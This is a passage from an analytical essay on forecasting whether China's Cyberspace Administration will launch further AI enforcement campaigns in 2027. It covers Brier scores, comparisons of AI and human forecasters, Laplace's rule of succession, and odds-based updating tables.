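Forecasting tournaments ask many people for probabilities on precisely worded questions and score them once the outcome is clear. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 0.75 chance that the CAC will launch another AI campaign in 2027 scores (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06, if it does, and (0 − 0.75)², or about 0.56, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

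One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events that a forecaster correctly gives a 0.75 chance will still fail to happen one time in four, so tournament organizers ask many questions.

Knowledge of a subject may help forecasters less than one would expect. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. These questions concerned global risks such as war, pandemics and AI, so the result may not extend to Chinese regulators, whose habits take years to learn.

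AI systems have improved rapidly and now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model on ForecastBench, its test for AI forecasters, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that performed statistically on par with superforecasters on the same benchmark. The answers to its questions were already available, so its web searches could have leaked them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that leaks affected 1.65 percent of that system's search results.

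In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

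In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville withdrew his 2025 argument that AI models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He cited a Metaculus tournament in which AI agents held five of the top ten places.

Two objections affect how well these results would apply to China. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, points out that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. More important here, the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) found that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price. Forecasters will seldom have a market price for a question about a provincial cyberspace office.

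Foreign governments also need answers to conditional questions, such as whether China would start testing for severe risks if Washington eased its chip controls. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that specialists still think they trail the best human forecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not show that one event would cause the other. For example, friendlier relations might lead Washington to ease its controls and China to begin testing, without either step causing the other.

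Progress in AI has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. Forecasters who underestimate what new models can do will probably also underestimate how soon an incident might push Beijing to act.

### A forecast for 2027

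The bot makers who did best on Metaculus in the fall of 2025 were much more likely than weaker competitors to calculate base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before. A forecast of Chinese enforcement can start the same way. The CAC launched a dedicated AI campaign in 2025 and another in 2026. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first sum by the second. Two launches in two years give (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 0.75.

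Neither campaign is known to have enforced testing for severe risks. If both count as failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next campaign enforces it at (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 0.25. The chance that the CAC launches a campaign in 2027 and that it enforces such tests is then 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

These figures are less certain than they look. The rule starts by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the record. After two launches in two years, there is a 90 percent probability that the true yearly chance lies between 0.37 and 0.98. Even if the chance of a launch were only 50 percent each spring, the CAC would have launched campaigns in both years one time in four.

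The answer also depends on which year the count starts. Starting in 2025 guarantees a success in the first year, because the launch that year is the reason for choosing it.

| Years counted | Launches | Laplace's estimate for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026, since the first AI campaign | 2 in 2 years | 0.75 |
| 2024–2026, full years since the generative AI rules took effect | 2 in 3 years | 0.60 |
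| 2023–2026, since the release of ChatGPT | 2 in 4 years | 0.50 |

The definition of "launch" matters as much. The Spring Festival clean-up of February 2026 included AI misuse, and a separate campaign on AI content harmful to minors began that summer. If every drive that mentions AI counts, another one in 2027 is close to certain.

What outsiders know about the CAC should also change these estimates. The CAC runs Qinglang every year and added targets to the AI campaign in 2026, so 0.75 is probably too low. The 0.25 is probably too high, because the rule would give the same figure for anything absent from both campaigns, however unlikely, and here the CAC has no specific duty to enforce. For 2027, 0.1 or less seems more reasonable.

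It would take decades to learn who forecasts well from one event a year. An analyst can learn faster by forecasting several smaller questions each year, such as whether the CAC will announce an AI campaign by 15 May, whether the notice will schedule it for at least four months, whether AI agents will be among the targets again, and whether the results of the first phase will appear within ten weeks, as they did in 2025 and 2026.

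### Limits of the public record

All of these small questions have answers because the CAC publishes them, which also limits what the answers show. A forecaster could accurately predict how many items will be removed in 2027 and learn nothing about compliance, since the CAC's totals count only enforcement actions.

The agencies also report on their own work, so a failed inspection or a warning that a company ignored may never be made public. Asking forecasters about "publicly reported" enforcement is fair, but the answer may differ from what happened.

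Relaxation is even harder to observe, because governments seldom announce that they will enforce a rule less. The Politburo's July 2021 correction on carbon was a rare exception, and outsiders still argued about its meaning. A provincial office that stops visiting a developer issues no notice. A gap in published penalties might mean that officials have lost interest, that companies are complying, or that recent penalties have not been reported yet. Forecasters therefore learn about crackdowns sooner and with more certainty than they learn about easing, which may lead them to expect more enforcement than occurs.

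Good forecasts may also weaken the enforcement they predict. In the toy model of deterrence, a firm that knew which months a campaign would cover complied only in those months. If a foreign analyst can work out that the next AI campaign will begin around 30 April, so can a developer in Hangzhou. A regulator who notices this has a reason to vary the date, which would make the timing harder to forecast.

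### What should change a forecast

A forecaster can update on new evidence by multiplying the odds of an event by how much more likely that evidence would be if the event were coming than if it weren't. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 0.75 probability of a campaign, or odds of 3 to 1, and the CAC's yearly plan would name AI misuse with a probability of 0.9 if a campaign were coming and 0.3 if not. If the plan names AI misuse, the odds triple to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. If it doesn't, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, and the probability drops to 0.30.

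The table applies this method to three forecasts for 2027. The third is for a heavy penalty on a large AI developer, such as a record fine or the suspension of its main service. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.2 after three years without such a penalty, but Zhang's reasons for expecting leniency justify a starting point nearer 0.1. All the multipliers are rough judgments.

| What an outsider might observe | Multiply the odds by | New probability |
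|---|---|---|
| **Another AI misuse campaign (start: 0.75)** | | |
| The CAC's yearly plan names AI misuse as a focus | 3 | 0.90 |
| The plan leaves AI out | 1/7 | 0.30 |
| No launch by the end of June | 1/10 | 0.23 |
| **The next campaign enforces severe-risk testing (start: 0.1)** | | |
| A binding rule requires such tests before the launch | 10 | 0.53 |
| The campaign notice lists such tests among its targets | 50 | 0.85 |
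| Officials publish an account of a serious incident at a Chinese developer | 3 | 0.25 |
| A top leader or Party journal warns again about loss of control | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| **A heavy penalty on a large developer (start: 0.1)** | | |
| An AI incident in China harms many people or causes unrest | 5 | 0.36 |
| The CAC publicly summons a leading developer | 4 | 0.31 |
| Growth stays strong for several quarters while Chinese models remain competitive | 1.5 | 0.14 |
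| Growth or technology shares fall sharply | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| A new AI rule ends up softer than its draft, with the NDRC high among the signatories | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| The CAC reports a record number of removals | 1 | 0.10 |

A binding rule matters far more than a speech because officials who run campaigns mostly enforce rules that already exist. The economic indicators get small multipliers because Singer and Sheehan's account rests on few past swings.

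A forecaster should not multiply all of these multipliers together. If a chatbot caused a public scandal, a leader's warning and a summons from the CAC might follow within days, and applying all three multipliers in full would count one event three times. Using only the largest would be more accurate.
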